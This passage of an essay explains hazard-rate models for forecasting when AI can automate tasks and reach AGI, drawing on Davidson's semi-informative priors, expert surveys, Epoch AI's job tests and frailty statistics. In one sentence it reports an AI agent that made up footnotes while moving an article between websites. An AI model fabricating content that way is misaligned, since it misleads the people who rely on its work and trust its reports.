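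Chains can also make adoption jump suddenly even when AI improves smoothly. In a two-step version of the model, AI's chance of success is α on the easy step and α¹¹ on the hard step, where α measures the general quality of AI. When α is between 0.5 and about 0.92, the firm uses AI only for the easy step. Above 0.92 it uses AI for both, even though at that threshold AI still fails at the hard step more than half the time.

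Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on what people use Claude for. Steps done by AI occur next to each other more often than they would by chance, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model put them in order, but they got similar results with business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence. The evidence is still indirect, because some workflows may suit AI better as a whole, for instance if all their records are digital. This would produce much the same pattern even if having AI do neighbouring steps didn't reduce checking.

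### Work that is not on the list

Demirer and colleagues take the set of steps as given and leave out the creation of new ones. Real jobs change, however, and much of the work in them consists of coordinating with others and knowing the context, which nobody writes down as a task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives a good illustration. In February, one of its researchers picked three tasks from work at Epoch and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI agents to do it:

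- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** The agent made a working site, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing. The researcher gave even odds that AI would succeed by late 2027.
- **Writing an article from supplied data.** After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the researcher still preferred to rewrite the article from scratch. Even odds of success came around late 2028 or early 2029.
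- **Moving a finished article to two websites.** This is about two hours of dull work for a person. One agent copied the main text to the first site but made up the footnotes. The researcher gave even odds by mid-2028.

These agents were from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. The last of the three dates is early 2029, but the researcher expected to keep the job for several years after AI could do large parts of it, because other work would become the bottleneck. For instance, Epoch AI's staff prepare questions before they record a podcast. If AI became better at that, the difficult part would be asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. People often discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them, so Epoch AI concludes that forecasts based on a fixed description of a job will probably be too early.

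As long as people keep inventing subtasks that AI can't do at first, AI can come to do nearly all subtasks without ever doing all of them. Suppose two such subtasks appear each year, and each has a hazard of 10% a year. The number that need a person settles at around 20, because at that point AI becomes able to do about two a year, as many as are added. If the hazard were ten times higher, about two would remain.

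A defender of subtask lists can reply that a list only has to predict well, not be complete, and there is some evidence for this. Across 141 occupations, Dominski and colleagues compared the rise in their scores between the first and last stages of AI with the share of workers who report using generative AI at work. The correlation was 0.71, so the scores account for about half of the variation in use, despite what O\*NET leaves out.

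That is a good reason to trust such lists for comparing how much AI will be used in different occupations, but a much weaker reason to trust them for predicting when AI can do all of a job. If a list were a random sample of a tenth of the work, the forecaster could correct for this by adding about 23 years to the forecast, assuming a hazard of 10% a year. But people leave out what they find hard to describe, and much of that is probably hard for AI to learn, so the list may lack the subtasks that AI will take longest to learn.

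### Asking about tasks and asking about occupations

Expert forecasts also depend on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. The clearest example is the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which gave 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,714 answered the question about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. The dates are outdated, because the survey took place about a year before the first reasoning models came out. The gap is harder to dismiss, because it was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In 2022, the two dates were 2060 and 2164.

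Many respondents may have believed that occupations contain something that isn't part of any task, but the questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations.

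The format of the answers also had a large effect. Respondents who gave a year for each probability put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. If the format alone can double the estimate, differences in wording could plausibly explain much of the gap between tasks and occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey from April and May 2026 is more recent, but it asks about tasks and occupations together in a single definition of AGI, so it can't show whether the gap still exists.

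Language models show a similar difference when they rate work. Dominski and colleagues had their three models score every task again as a whole, without the list of subtasks. The average score for agents fell from 47 to 33 with Claude, from 43 to 34 with Google's model and from 41 to 39 with OpenAI's. The scores based on subtasks predicted AI use slightly better, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.70 for the rise up to reasoning models. This modestly favours cutting work up, but it doesn't show which set of scores has the right level. A forecaster who asks experts or language models for hazard rates should therefore ask about some of the work both in pieces and as a whole, and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty in the date.

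## Where do the hazard rates come from?

A forecaster has to give each subtask a hazard rate, which can come from how often similar things have happened or from expert judgement. Either kind of rate can be measured per year or per unit of some input to AI research, such as researchers or computing power, and this choice of measure can change the forecast by a factor of three or more.

Past frequency works well when there are many events to count. The research group AI Impacts looked at how long notable mathematical conjectures stayed open and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. For subtasks that AI has never managed, the count is zero. Suppose forecasters have watched 20 independent subtasks for three years and AI still can't do any of them. If the hazard were 5% a year, the chance of seeing no successes would be exp(−20 × 3 × 0.05), or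 about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. But the record hardly helps to distinguish 0.5% a year from 0.05%, and the expected wait is ten times longer at the lower rate. Using the rate for subtasks that AI has already automated doesn't solve the problem, because those were probably easier.

So the forecaster needs an estimate of the rate before any success has occurred. Davidson's 2021 report is the most developed treatment of this problem. It considers AGI as a single event, but its method works equally well for a single subtask.

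### Laplace's rule and its first year

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed a fixed but unknown daily chance and treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success in the next trial is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. After 64 years of failure, the chance of 16 more years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The remaining 20% is the chance of AGI by 2036 mentioned earlier.

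One problem with Laplace's rule is that it gives even odds in the first year, which would have meant a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of 1956. The result also depends on the length of a trial, and counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for this second problem. If an event has not happened in n years, the corrected rule gives it a chance of m/(n + m) of happening in the next m years, whatever the length of a trial. With 64 years behind us and 16 ahead, that is still 20%. A comment in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends the more basic remedy of starting with a lower chance for the first trial.

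### Why the estimate falls when the rate does not

Davidson does this by letting the forecaster choose four inputs: the first-trial probability, the number of "virtual successes", the date when the trials begin, and what counts as a trial. The first two determine the formula. Let the first-trial probability be 1/N and the number of virtual successes v. The forecaster starts as if there had already been v successes in vN imaginary trials, which is a success rate of 1/N. Each real failure adds one trial and no success, so after n failures the rate is v/(vN + n), or

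estimated chance in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case with N = 2 and v = 1.

One of Davidson's examples shows why the estimate falls with each failure. Suppose a coin toss has decided whether a button makes a sound on 80% of presses or on only 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a sound is 40.5%, the average of the two. If the first press is silent, the button is probably the 1% kind, so our estimate for the second press drops to 14%, even though the button itself hasn't changed.

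The drop is large there because a silent press was quite surprising. If success was always unlikely, a failure carries little information. The table compares Laplace's rule with Davidson's central choice, a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success:

| Years of failure | Next-year chance, Laplace | Next-year chance, starting from 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.32% |
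| 64 (end of 2020) | 1.5% | 0.27% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.17% |

With one virtual success, the yearly chances combine as neatly as they did for Laplace. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

For the sixteen years to 2036, the probability is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. Without the 64 failures, it would have been 5.1%. Decades of failed attempts are therefore a weak argument that AGI is unlikely soon, and a very low forecast has to come mainly from a low first-trial probability.

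### Choosing the inputs

Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with four groups of other achievements. He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures the list left out. A cautious reading gave AGI a 25% chance in its first century, which corresponds to 1/300, and an optimistic one gave 1/50. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested a ceiling of about 1/130. Mathematical conjectures suggested 1/170, but he thought them the least relevant group. He also considered how many transformative technologies scientists were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance of success, we should expect several per decade, so he set another rough ceiling at 1/100.

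He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. He acknowledges that none of the comparisons is strong.

The number of virtual successes determines how much the forecaster's estimate falls after repeated failures. If the estimate starts at 1/100, fifty failures lower it to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/150 with one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson found the first change too large and the last too small, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1. With a starting estimate of 1/300, going from 0.5 to 1 raises the 2036 figure only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

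The start date matters little for the same reason. Starting in 2000, roughly when a rich buyer could first afford as much computing power as a human brain may use, gives 4.8% instead of 4.2%. One could also start in 5000 BC, since people have arguably tried to automate their work since antiquity. Davidson weighted the years by economic growth, so the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 220 trials, and got 2.7%. Counting every year as a full trial gives 0.2%, but a year in ancient Egypt brought much less technical progress than a year today.

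### Changing the clock

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight as chances to build AGI, though far more people worked on AI in 2020. Davidson's second clock therefore counts a trial each time the total number of researcher-years spent on AI grows by 1%. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort needed. If the total grows exponentially at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of trials, but trials would become rarer if the number of researchers stopped growing.

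He set the first-trial probability by assuming that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, and that the calendar-year forecast would hold for such a field. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so each year contained about two and a half times as many 1% steps as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 160 trials, and the next 16 years as about 40. The earlier formula gives 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, so two and a half times as many trials only double the probability.

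The third clock counts 1% increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Davidson estimated that the price of computing had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude since 1956 and would fall by two more by 2036. OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. He considered a cautious case, where the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, and an aggressive case, where it would cost $100 billion. To convert research into computing, he used a well-known image-recognition test on which better algorithms had cut the computing needed by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total research had roughly doubled. Since 44 is about five and a half doublings, he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing. This gives 7% in the cautious case and 13% in the aggressive one.

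His central figure of 15% is higher because he averaged this method with three others based on biology. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in thirty years. The other two use the much larger amount that evolution may have needed, and they start counting failures only from when training runs became big enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks. That happened so recently that hardly any failures count against AGI. The 15% therefore depends a good deal on a late start date and speculative figures about brains, as well as on the speed of the clock.

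| Clock | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson combined the clocks by giving each a weight of 30% and assigning the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then shifted weight away from any version in which AGI would probably have arrived by 2020. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%.

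### What has happened since 2021

AGI in Davidson's sense has not arrived, since METR still found research work in its 2026 tests that AI can't do usefully. Counting by calendar years, there have now been 70 years without AGI and ten remain until 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is 10/379, or 2.6%. Nearly all of the fall in this figure comes from having fewer years left, since the chance for the next year only fell from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson had calculated in advance that his overall figure would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025.

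Trials counted by computing have accumulated much faster than in Davidson's cautious case. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a level the cautious case did not reach until 2036. Under Davidson's conversion from spending to trials, the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 alone equals about 15 ordinary years of trials. Those trials failed too, but that lowers the estimate only a little, while continued fast growth would fit many more trials into the next ten years.

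The larger change is in what AI can do, which the model deliberately ignores, counting only inputs and failures. Davidson warned that this made its short-term forecasts too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low. AI can now do a large part of the work of software engineers and some of the work of researchers, but the model still counts each year without AGI as another failure. Davidson also noted that forecasters who can measure a project's progress should extrapolate from that instead. He later did something similar in a model that ties the automation of tasks to computing power.

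### When AGI takes several achievements

A single event is a poor description of AGI if AI has to master many separate abilities. Davidson therefore tried a version in which several independent achievements are all necessary, each with its own first-trial probability and its own falling estimate. To see only the effect of the number of achievements, he kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at about 25%. With two achievements, each then needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100, because each has a 50% chance in a century and half of a half is a quarter. On calendar years the two versions compare as follows:

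| Chance of AGI | One achievement | Two achievements |
|---|---|---|
| By 1966 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| By 2020 | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| By 2036 | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| By 2056 | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| By 2036, given none by 2020 | 4.2% | 5.4% |

Requiring two achievements makes early success much less likely, since both would have to come quickly. The total probability for the century is fixed, so the probability lost from the first decades moves to later ones, and the 2036 figure rises slightly. With a hundred achievements it is still only 6.9%. When Davidson simulated achievements that must come in sequence, he found a longer initial period with little chance of success. With ten steps, the yearly chance took about fifty years to overtake the simple model's, and after that the two stayed within a factor of about two.

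The 2036 figure moves so little because the forecaster knows only that the set was incomplete in 2020, when there might have been fifty achievements still to come or just one. A forecaster who knows that several are missing gets a very different answer. If each missing achievement has failed for 64 years and follows Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one missing, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. The chance would still be 0.8% if AI had already managed 997 out of 1,000 achievements, because they are assumed to be independent, so the forecaster learns nothing about the last three from the rest.

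Subtask models are in this second situation. They start from a list that shows which subtasks AI can't do, so the small change in Davidson's 2036 figure shouldn't reassure a forecaster. A sensible forecaster would still learn from the 997 successes, using them to raise the rates for similar subtasks that remain and, to a lesser extent, for very different ones.

### Does a first-trial probability mean anything?

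Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model sympathetically but points out how heavily it leans on the first-trial probability, which comes from a subjective choice of comparisons. (The review gives Davidson's best guess for it as 4%. That is his calendar-year result for 2036; the guess was 1/300.)

Some readers of the review objected more fundamentally that AGI had no chance of being built in 1957, so it makes no sense to give the first year a probability and derive the later ones from it. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even with centuries of work. The chance was zero until people understood electricity and had suitable materials, and then it rose steeply. A defender of constant odds replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of filament materials, and that each new one was about as likely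 to work as the last. But Edison's search was a short period at the end of a long history, and the model covers the whole history.

Davidson accepts that the early probabilities are unrealistic and gives three replies. First, the forecaster can start counting later. Second, the forecaster can assume that AGI requires several achievements, which puts the probability close to zero in the first years and changes it by less than a factor of two in later years. Third, the forecaster doesn't have to believe that the trials are real, because they are a way to describe how much time or effort AGI might take. With one virtual success, for example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds that AGI takes less than 300 years.

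I think the third reply convincingly answers the charge of meaninglessness, because people can argue about a median of 300 years, but it doesn't make the number any better supported. A forecaster who thinks a median of 100 years was more reasonable in 1956 gets a 2036 figure twice as high, and there is little evidence to settle which median is better. A reader's comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests checking whether the same prior works for other technologies in the same groups, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson lists a similar test as future work, using technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter.

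### Turning survey answers into rates

Experts can take account of what AI can already do, which Davidson's model can't. If they forecast the share of tasks automated at several dates, we can calculate hazard rates from how fast the remaining share shrinks. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 what percentage of the tasks that humans are paid to do AI could feasibly do. Of the 406 people who agreed to take part, 164 completed the survey. Their median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

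The share left to humans therefore falls from 78.5% to 60% and then to 40%. If it shrinks by a constant fraction within each period, the yearly hazards are

1 − (60/78.5)^(1/5) = 5.2%, and then 1 − (40/60)^(1/5) = 7.8%.

The gain grows only from 18.5 to 20 percentage points, but the hazard rises by half because fewer tasks remain when the second gain begins. The respondents also gave even odds that AI could do 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. Adding these answers to the series gives a hazard of about 9% a year both from year 10 to year 25 and from year 25 to year 50. The respondents expected AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks at a steady rate, with no sign that the last ones would be especially hard to automate.

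These rates are rough. On a separate question, the median respondent gave even odds that AI could do half of all tasks in ten years, which doesn't fit well with the median forecast of 60% for the same date. Using 50% instead of 60% lowers the average hazard over the first decade from about 6.5% a year to 4.4%. Fifteen respondents gave answers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpreted as "never" for at least one milestone. The forecast for 2023 is also hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure the share of tasks AI can do. The language models that Dominski and colleagues used to rate tasks gave widely different estimates of it.

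The survey also gives a hazard for reaching a threshold, as opposed to completing a single task. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of reaching the threshold of 99% of tasks within 25 years, 50% within 50 and 90% within 99. These answers imply an average hazard of 0.4% a year in the first 25 years, 2.4% in the next 25 and 3.3% after that. A model with many subtasks also produces a rising hazard, as the earlier example of a task with five subtasks showed, whereas in Davidson's model of AGI as a single event, success is most likely in the first year.

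## Why does the model predict a slowdown before human level?

AI conference attendees in the 2018 survey expected AI to keep automating about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Even if they were right, progress would seem to slow before AI reached human-level performance. "Slowdown" can mean that AI automates fewer subtasks each year, that the remaining subtasks have a lower hazard, or that the last few take a very long time. These have different causes, and a model with equal, constant hazard rates produces all of them except the falling hazard.

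### Depletion

If we again take a hundred subtasks, each with a constant hazard of 10% a year, AI automates on average 63 of them in the first decade, 23 in the second, 9 in the third and 3 in the fourth. The hazard stays the same, but it applies to fewer and fewer subtasks. This depletion is also why the average wait for the next subtask to be automated grows from 0.1 years for the first to 10 years for the last, even if the last is no harder than the others.

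Going from 90% to 99% takes 23 years in this model, as long as going from nothing to 90%. Someone who watched only the automated share could easily conclude that AI had stalled. The hazard is a better guide because it measures automation relative to the subtasks that remain. If AI automates 9 of the 95 remaining subtasks in one year and 3 of 32 in a later year, the count has fallen by two thirds but the hazard has hardly changed.

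### Sorting by difficulty

If some subtasks are easier than others, AI tends to automate the easy ones first, and the average hazard falls even though no single subtask's hazard changes. Suppose that half of the subtasks have a hazard of 50% a year and the other half 2%. The average starts at 26%, but within a few years nearly everything left is hard:

| Year | Easy subtasks among those left | Average hazard | Automated share | Automated share if the hazard stayed at 26% |
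|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 28% | 15% | 34% | 41% |
| 5 | 8% | 6% | 51% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 59% | 93% |
| 20 | almost none | 2.0% | 66% | 99% |

A forecaster who measured the hazard rate at the start and assumed it would stay constant would expect AI to reach 90% in about nine years, but in the model it takes 80 years.

Statisticians call a hidden difference of this kind frailty. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985), the classic account, uses oil as one example. Over a century, finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling, even though geologists were not getting worse at their jobs. The biggest and easiest fields tend to be found first, and this can outweigh a steady improvement in skill. Similarly, the average hazard for subtasks could fall even as AI researchers got better at their work.

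Banks see the same effect in pools of mortgages, where the borrowers most inclined to refinance leave first. Lesniewski (2026), in *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models*, gives an exact rule for how fast the average hazard changes:

change in average hazard = average change in individual hazards − variance of individual hazards.

Both terms on the right cover only the cases that remain. In the example above, the individual hazards never change, so only the variance term affects the average. Each hazard is 24 percentage points away from the average of 26%, which makes the variance 0.24², or 0.058. The average hazard therefore initially falls at a rate of about 5.8 percentage points a year, and after one year it is 20.3%. Since a variance is never negative, sorting alone can't make the average hazard rise.

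### The general formula and its long tail

A real list would have a whole range of hazards instead of two. A common choice is to assume that they follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive numbers that is easy to work with. The forecaster has to choose the mean hazard m and the squared coefficient of variation c, which is the variance divided by m². If c is zero, all the subtasks have the same hazard. (In the two-group example c is 0.85.) In this notation, Lesniewski's result is

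remaining share = (1 + cmt)^(−1/c)

average hazard = m / (1 + cmt).

With a mean hazard of 10% a year, AI reaches these shares after the following numbers of years:

| c | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 23 | 46 |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 31 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 43 | 180 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 990 |

Differences in difficulty hardly affect the first half of the work, but they largely determine how long the last part takes. With equal hazards, each halving of the remaining share takes the same time. With gamma-distributed hazards, each halving takes 2^c times as long as the one before, so if c is 1 and the first halving takes 10 years, the next two take 20 and 40. The last part takes so long because a gamma distribution always includes some hazards very close to zero, and the subtasks with those hazards make up more and more of what is left.

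After a long time the average hazard is close to 1/(ct), which doesn't depend on m. If c is 1, the average hazard after a century is 0.91% for a list that started at 10%, and 0.95% for one that started at 20%. So a forecaster could measure the early rate of automation perfectly and still know very little about when the last subtasks will be automated. When c is 1 or more, the mean wait for even a single subtask is infinite, although at c = 1 the median is only ten years for the list that started at 10%.

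Davidson's rule for the chance of AGI in the next trial has the same form, with m as the first-trial probability and c as one divided by the number of virtual successes. In that rule, however, the chance falls because the forecaster learns about one unknown rate, not because of sorting.

*Stochastic frailty models for modeling and forecasting mortality* (2021) calls the gamma distribution a good default because, for many starting distributions, the mix among the survivors gradually approaches a gamma. The survivors then stay equally unequal relative to their average, so the sorting never ends, whereas in the two-group example it ends and the hazard settles at 2%.

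Other distributions give much shorter tails. The same paper discusses the inverse Gaussian, under which the survivors become more alike. With m at 10% and c at 1, the inverse Gaussian reaches the halfway point at 9.3 years, close to the gamma's 10, but reaches 99% after about 150 years instead of 990. Data from the first half of the process would hardly help to choose between the two distributions.

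A similar long tail appears when an AI model tries the same problems many times, with attempts in place of years. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts by a family of small language models at 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance of still having no correct answer fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected when each attempt has the same chance of success. Averaged over all the problems, that chance fell much more slowly, following a power law, because the models had a tiny chance of success on a few problems.

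Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that how quickly the average falls in the long run depends on how many problems have success rates near zero. For subtasks, the length of the tail therefore depends on the ones AI has almost no chance of automating soon, which also have the least data.

### A slowdown from scarce data

Automation can also have a long tail when all tasks are about equally hard. In the theoretical paper *Data-Driven Automation* (June 2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia assume that AI needs data about each task and that doing the task produces this data. Workers therefore produce the data that AI later uses to replace them. The productivity of capital (here, AI and the machines it runs on) in a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data about that task and η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.2, doubling productivity takes 32 times as much data. Each task goes to capital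 or labour, whichever is cheaper.

In the long run, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time:

labour's share of tasks ∝ t^(−η/(1−η)).

The exponent follows from two steps. First, more productive capital does more of a task and so generates data faster. Data (D) grow at a rate proportional to D^η, which makes D proportional to t^(1/(1−η)) and productivity proportional to t^(η/(1−η)). Second, the model has a fixed number of workers, all of whom keep working. On a task that costs the same whether capital or labour does it, the two produce the same quantity. When capital becomes twice as productive, workers can match that output only by concentrating on about half as many tasks. Once most tasks are automated, labour's share of tasks is therefore inversely proportional to capital's productivity.

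If η is 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, and elapsed time must grow sixteenfold for labour's share to halve. This decline is as slow as the tail of a gamma mixture with c = 4. If η is 0.5, the share halves whenever elapsed time doubles.

In the early phase, while the initial data still outweigh the data that production has added, the automated share grows by about the same amount each year. In a simulation with η at 0.2, automation slows progressively once AI does about 95% of tasks. Farboodi and colleagues chose the simulation's parameters for illustration, so the 95% is not an estimate of when automation would slow in a real economy.

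Sorting has almost no effect in that simulation, because all the tasks start with the same data and benefit from it almost equally. Progress slows because the returns to data diminish. People also keep the last tasks because they cost less than AI, even though AI could do the work. This slowdown therefore delays human-level performance only under definitions that require AI to compete on cost, as Davidson's does.

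The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Data come from production.** AI companies also pay lawyers, doctors and other experts to create training data. The paper treats this as a way to get started on tasks that AI can't yet do at all. If such data became cheap for every task, AI could improve at a task without having to wait for more of it to be done.
- **Data about one task don't help with others.** When the researchers relaxed this in simulations, automation got a one-time boost but its long-run pace stayed the same. Strong spillovers within one group of tasks, such as software, can even delay the rest, because capital becomes so productive there that it is not worth moving elsewhere.
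- **Tasks can't replace each other too easily.** If they can, and there are no spillovers, capital may concentrate on the tasks with the most data, and full automation may never come.
- **The amount of capital is fixed.** When households can save and invest in more capital, a version of the model with identical tasks reaches full automation in finite time.

The assumption of fixed capital matters most, since dropping it can eliminate the long tail. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that the assumption may fit a shorter period in which supply chains limit how fast firms can add computing power. The power law is therefore more convincing as a forecast for such a period than for the end of automation.

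### When the prediction fails

Sorting lowers the average hazard only if individual hazards rise too slowly to offset it. If every subtask's hazard grows by the same percentage each year, then by Lesniewski's rule, annual growth of c × m cancels the effect of sorting at the start. With gamma-distributed hazards, m at 10% and c at 1, growth of 10% a year keeps the average at exactly 10% forever. AI then reaches 99% in 46 years, compared with 990 years without growth. With growth of only 5% a year, the average falls at first but levels off at 5%, and AI reaches 99% in 78 years.

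So even modest growth in all the hazards removes most of the tail. AI that helps with AI research could raise all the yearly hazards together, while slower growth in computing power would lower them.

The average can also fall for a while and then recover. In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, the hazards of two groups both rise steadily. The observed hazard rises with them, drops when the higher-risk group has nearly died out, and then rises again.

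*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* found similar gains on short and long tasks, which is some evidence that AI's success rates are rising together. The paper projects that, if the trend continues, AI will complete most of the text-based tasks in the study to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. It projects near-perfect success at the quality of an average worker around 2035.

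Progress slows near the end of this projection only because fewer failures remain to eliminate (depletion). On the study's fitted curve, the failure rate falls by a larger percentage each year as AI improves, and that percentage is more than 50% larger at 95% success than at 60%. Sorting, which leaves the hardest failures for last, would make the percentage smaller. The curve is only weak evidence against sorting, however, because its shape produces the increase and most of the observed tasks had estimated success rates between 44% and 67%. The study also excludes purely physical work, which may be among the slowest to automate.

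The slowdown can also end abruptly if a single advance automates all the remaining subtasks. Suppose hazard rates are gamma-distributed with c = 1, but each year there is also a 1% chance of a general advance that lets AI do everything. That added chance reduces the mean wait for human-level performance from infinity to at most 100 years. Until the advance happens, though, progress would still look like a long tail. Slow progress on the last subtasks is therefore only weak evidence that they won't all be automated at once.

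A limit on how hard subtasks can be also shortens the tail. If no subtask has a hazard below 2%, the average can't fall below 2%. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by the computing power they need. If there is a maximum requirement, growing computing power eventually exceeds it and AI can do every task. If there are subtasks that AI never takes over, the average hazard instead falls to zero and the automated share never reaches 100%.

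### Telling a real slowdown from a change in the mix

If the average hazard has fallen from 26% to 6% in five years, AI may have become slower at automating every kind of subtask, or it may have finished most of the easy ones. The yearly totals aren't enough to tell which. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (Patricio, 2026) proves this for a standard model of human mortality, in which the risk of death falls during childhood. Exactly the same curve results whether every child becomes more robust with age, or newborns carry different numbers of hidden vulnerabilities, each with a constant risk, and those with the most tend to die first.

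The two explanations predict the same future for a fixed list of subtasks, as long as the same curve continues, but they differ for new work. If a new job appears in year five with the same mix of easy and hard subtasks as the old one had at the start, its average hazard starts at 26% if only the old job's mix has changed, but at 6% if AI has become slower at everything.

A forecaster could therefore follow several lists that start at different times, or sort one list by expected difficulty before AI automates any of it. Anyone who rates difficulty afterwards will tend to call the remaining subtasks hard. In the two-group example, the hazard would stay at 50% for the easy subtasks and 2% for the hard ones. If the hazard fell within each group as well, either AI progress had slowed or the groups still mixed easy and hard subtasks.

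Labour economists face the same problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work for longer are less likely to find a job in the next month, perhaps because long unemployment hurts their chances or because the most employable people have already found jobs. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) separates the two explanations using differences in how much notice workers got before a layoff.

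A similar comparison for AI would need two sets of subtasks that were alike at the start, with developers starting work on one set several years before the other. Once both sets were getting the same effort, the forecaster would compare the hazards of the subtasks that remained in each. A lower hazard in the set with the head start would suggest sorting, because that set would have lost more of its easy subtasks. If progress had slowed equally on all subtasks, the two hazards would be about the same.

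Hard subtasks produce few events, so their hazard rates are again difficult to estimate in practice. Among fifty subtasks, a hazard of 2% a year would give about nine successes in ten years and a hazard of 1% about five, a difference that could be due to chance.

Repeated measurements of the same subtask help much more. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes a well-known study of aircraft failures. The pooled data showed a failure rate that fell over time, but because each plane had failed several times, the statistician Frank Proschan could examine the planes separately. Each plane's failures were consistent with a constant rate, and the rates differed between planes.

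AI automates a subtask only once, but developers can test every new model many times on the same unautomated subtasks and record how often it succeeds. If success rates on those subtasks keep rising as fast as before, a falling average hazard is probably due to a change in which subtasks remain. If the rates rise more slowly, progress on those subtasks has slowed.

Even this method can't measure very low success rates. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success will usually fail all of a thousand attempts, just like a model with no chance. To deal with this, Schaeffer and colleagues count the problems that a model never solves and fit a distribution of success rates that matches the count. On simulated data, their method estimated the speed of the long-run decline with about a tenth of the error of ordinary curve fitting. However, a computer can easily mark answers to mathematics problems,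 whereas a person has to judge whether each attempt at designing an evaluation is useful.

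## How do forecasters link subtasks to computing power?

AI has had too few successes on the hardest subtasks for forecasters to count, but computing power is easy to measure and has grown quickly for decades. Several forecasters therefore assume that AI becomes able to do a subtask once the computing power used to build the AI reaches that subtask's threshold. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so these forecasters multiply computing power by the gain in algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. If a company uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold.

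Suppose AI can't yet do five subtasks of a job, and their thresholds are 3, 10, 30, 300 and 100,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, AI can do two of them after one year, three after two years and four after three, but the last one takes five years. If it grows only threefold each year, the last one takes ten and a half years. For a long list of subtasks, the automation curve gives the automated share at each level of effective compute.

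Nobody knows the threshold of any particular subtask that AI can't do yet, so forecasters assume a distribution of thresholds. They measure progress by the natural logarithm of effective compute, which rises by one unit whenever effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. The hazard then has two parts:

yearly hazard = hazard per log unit × log units gained per year.

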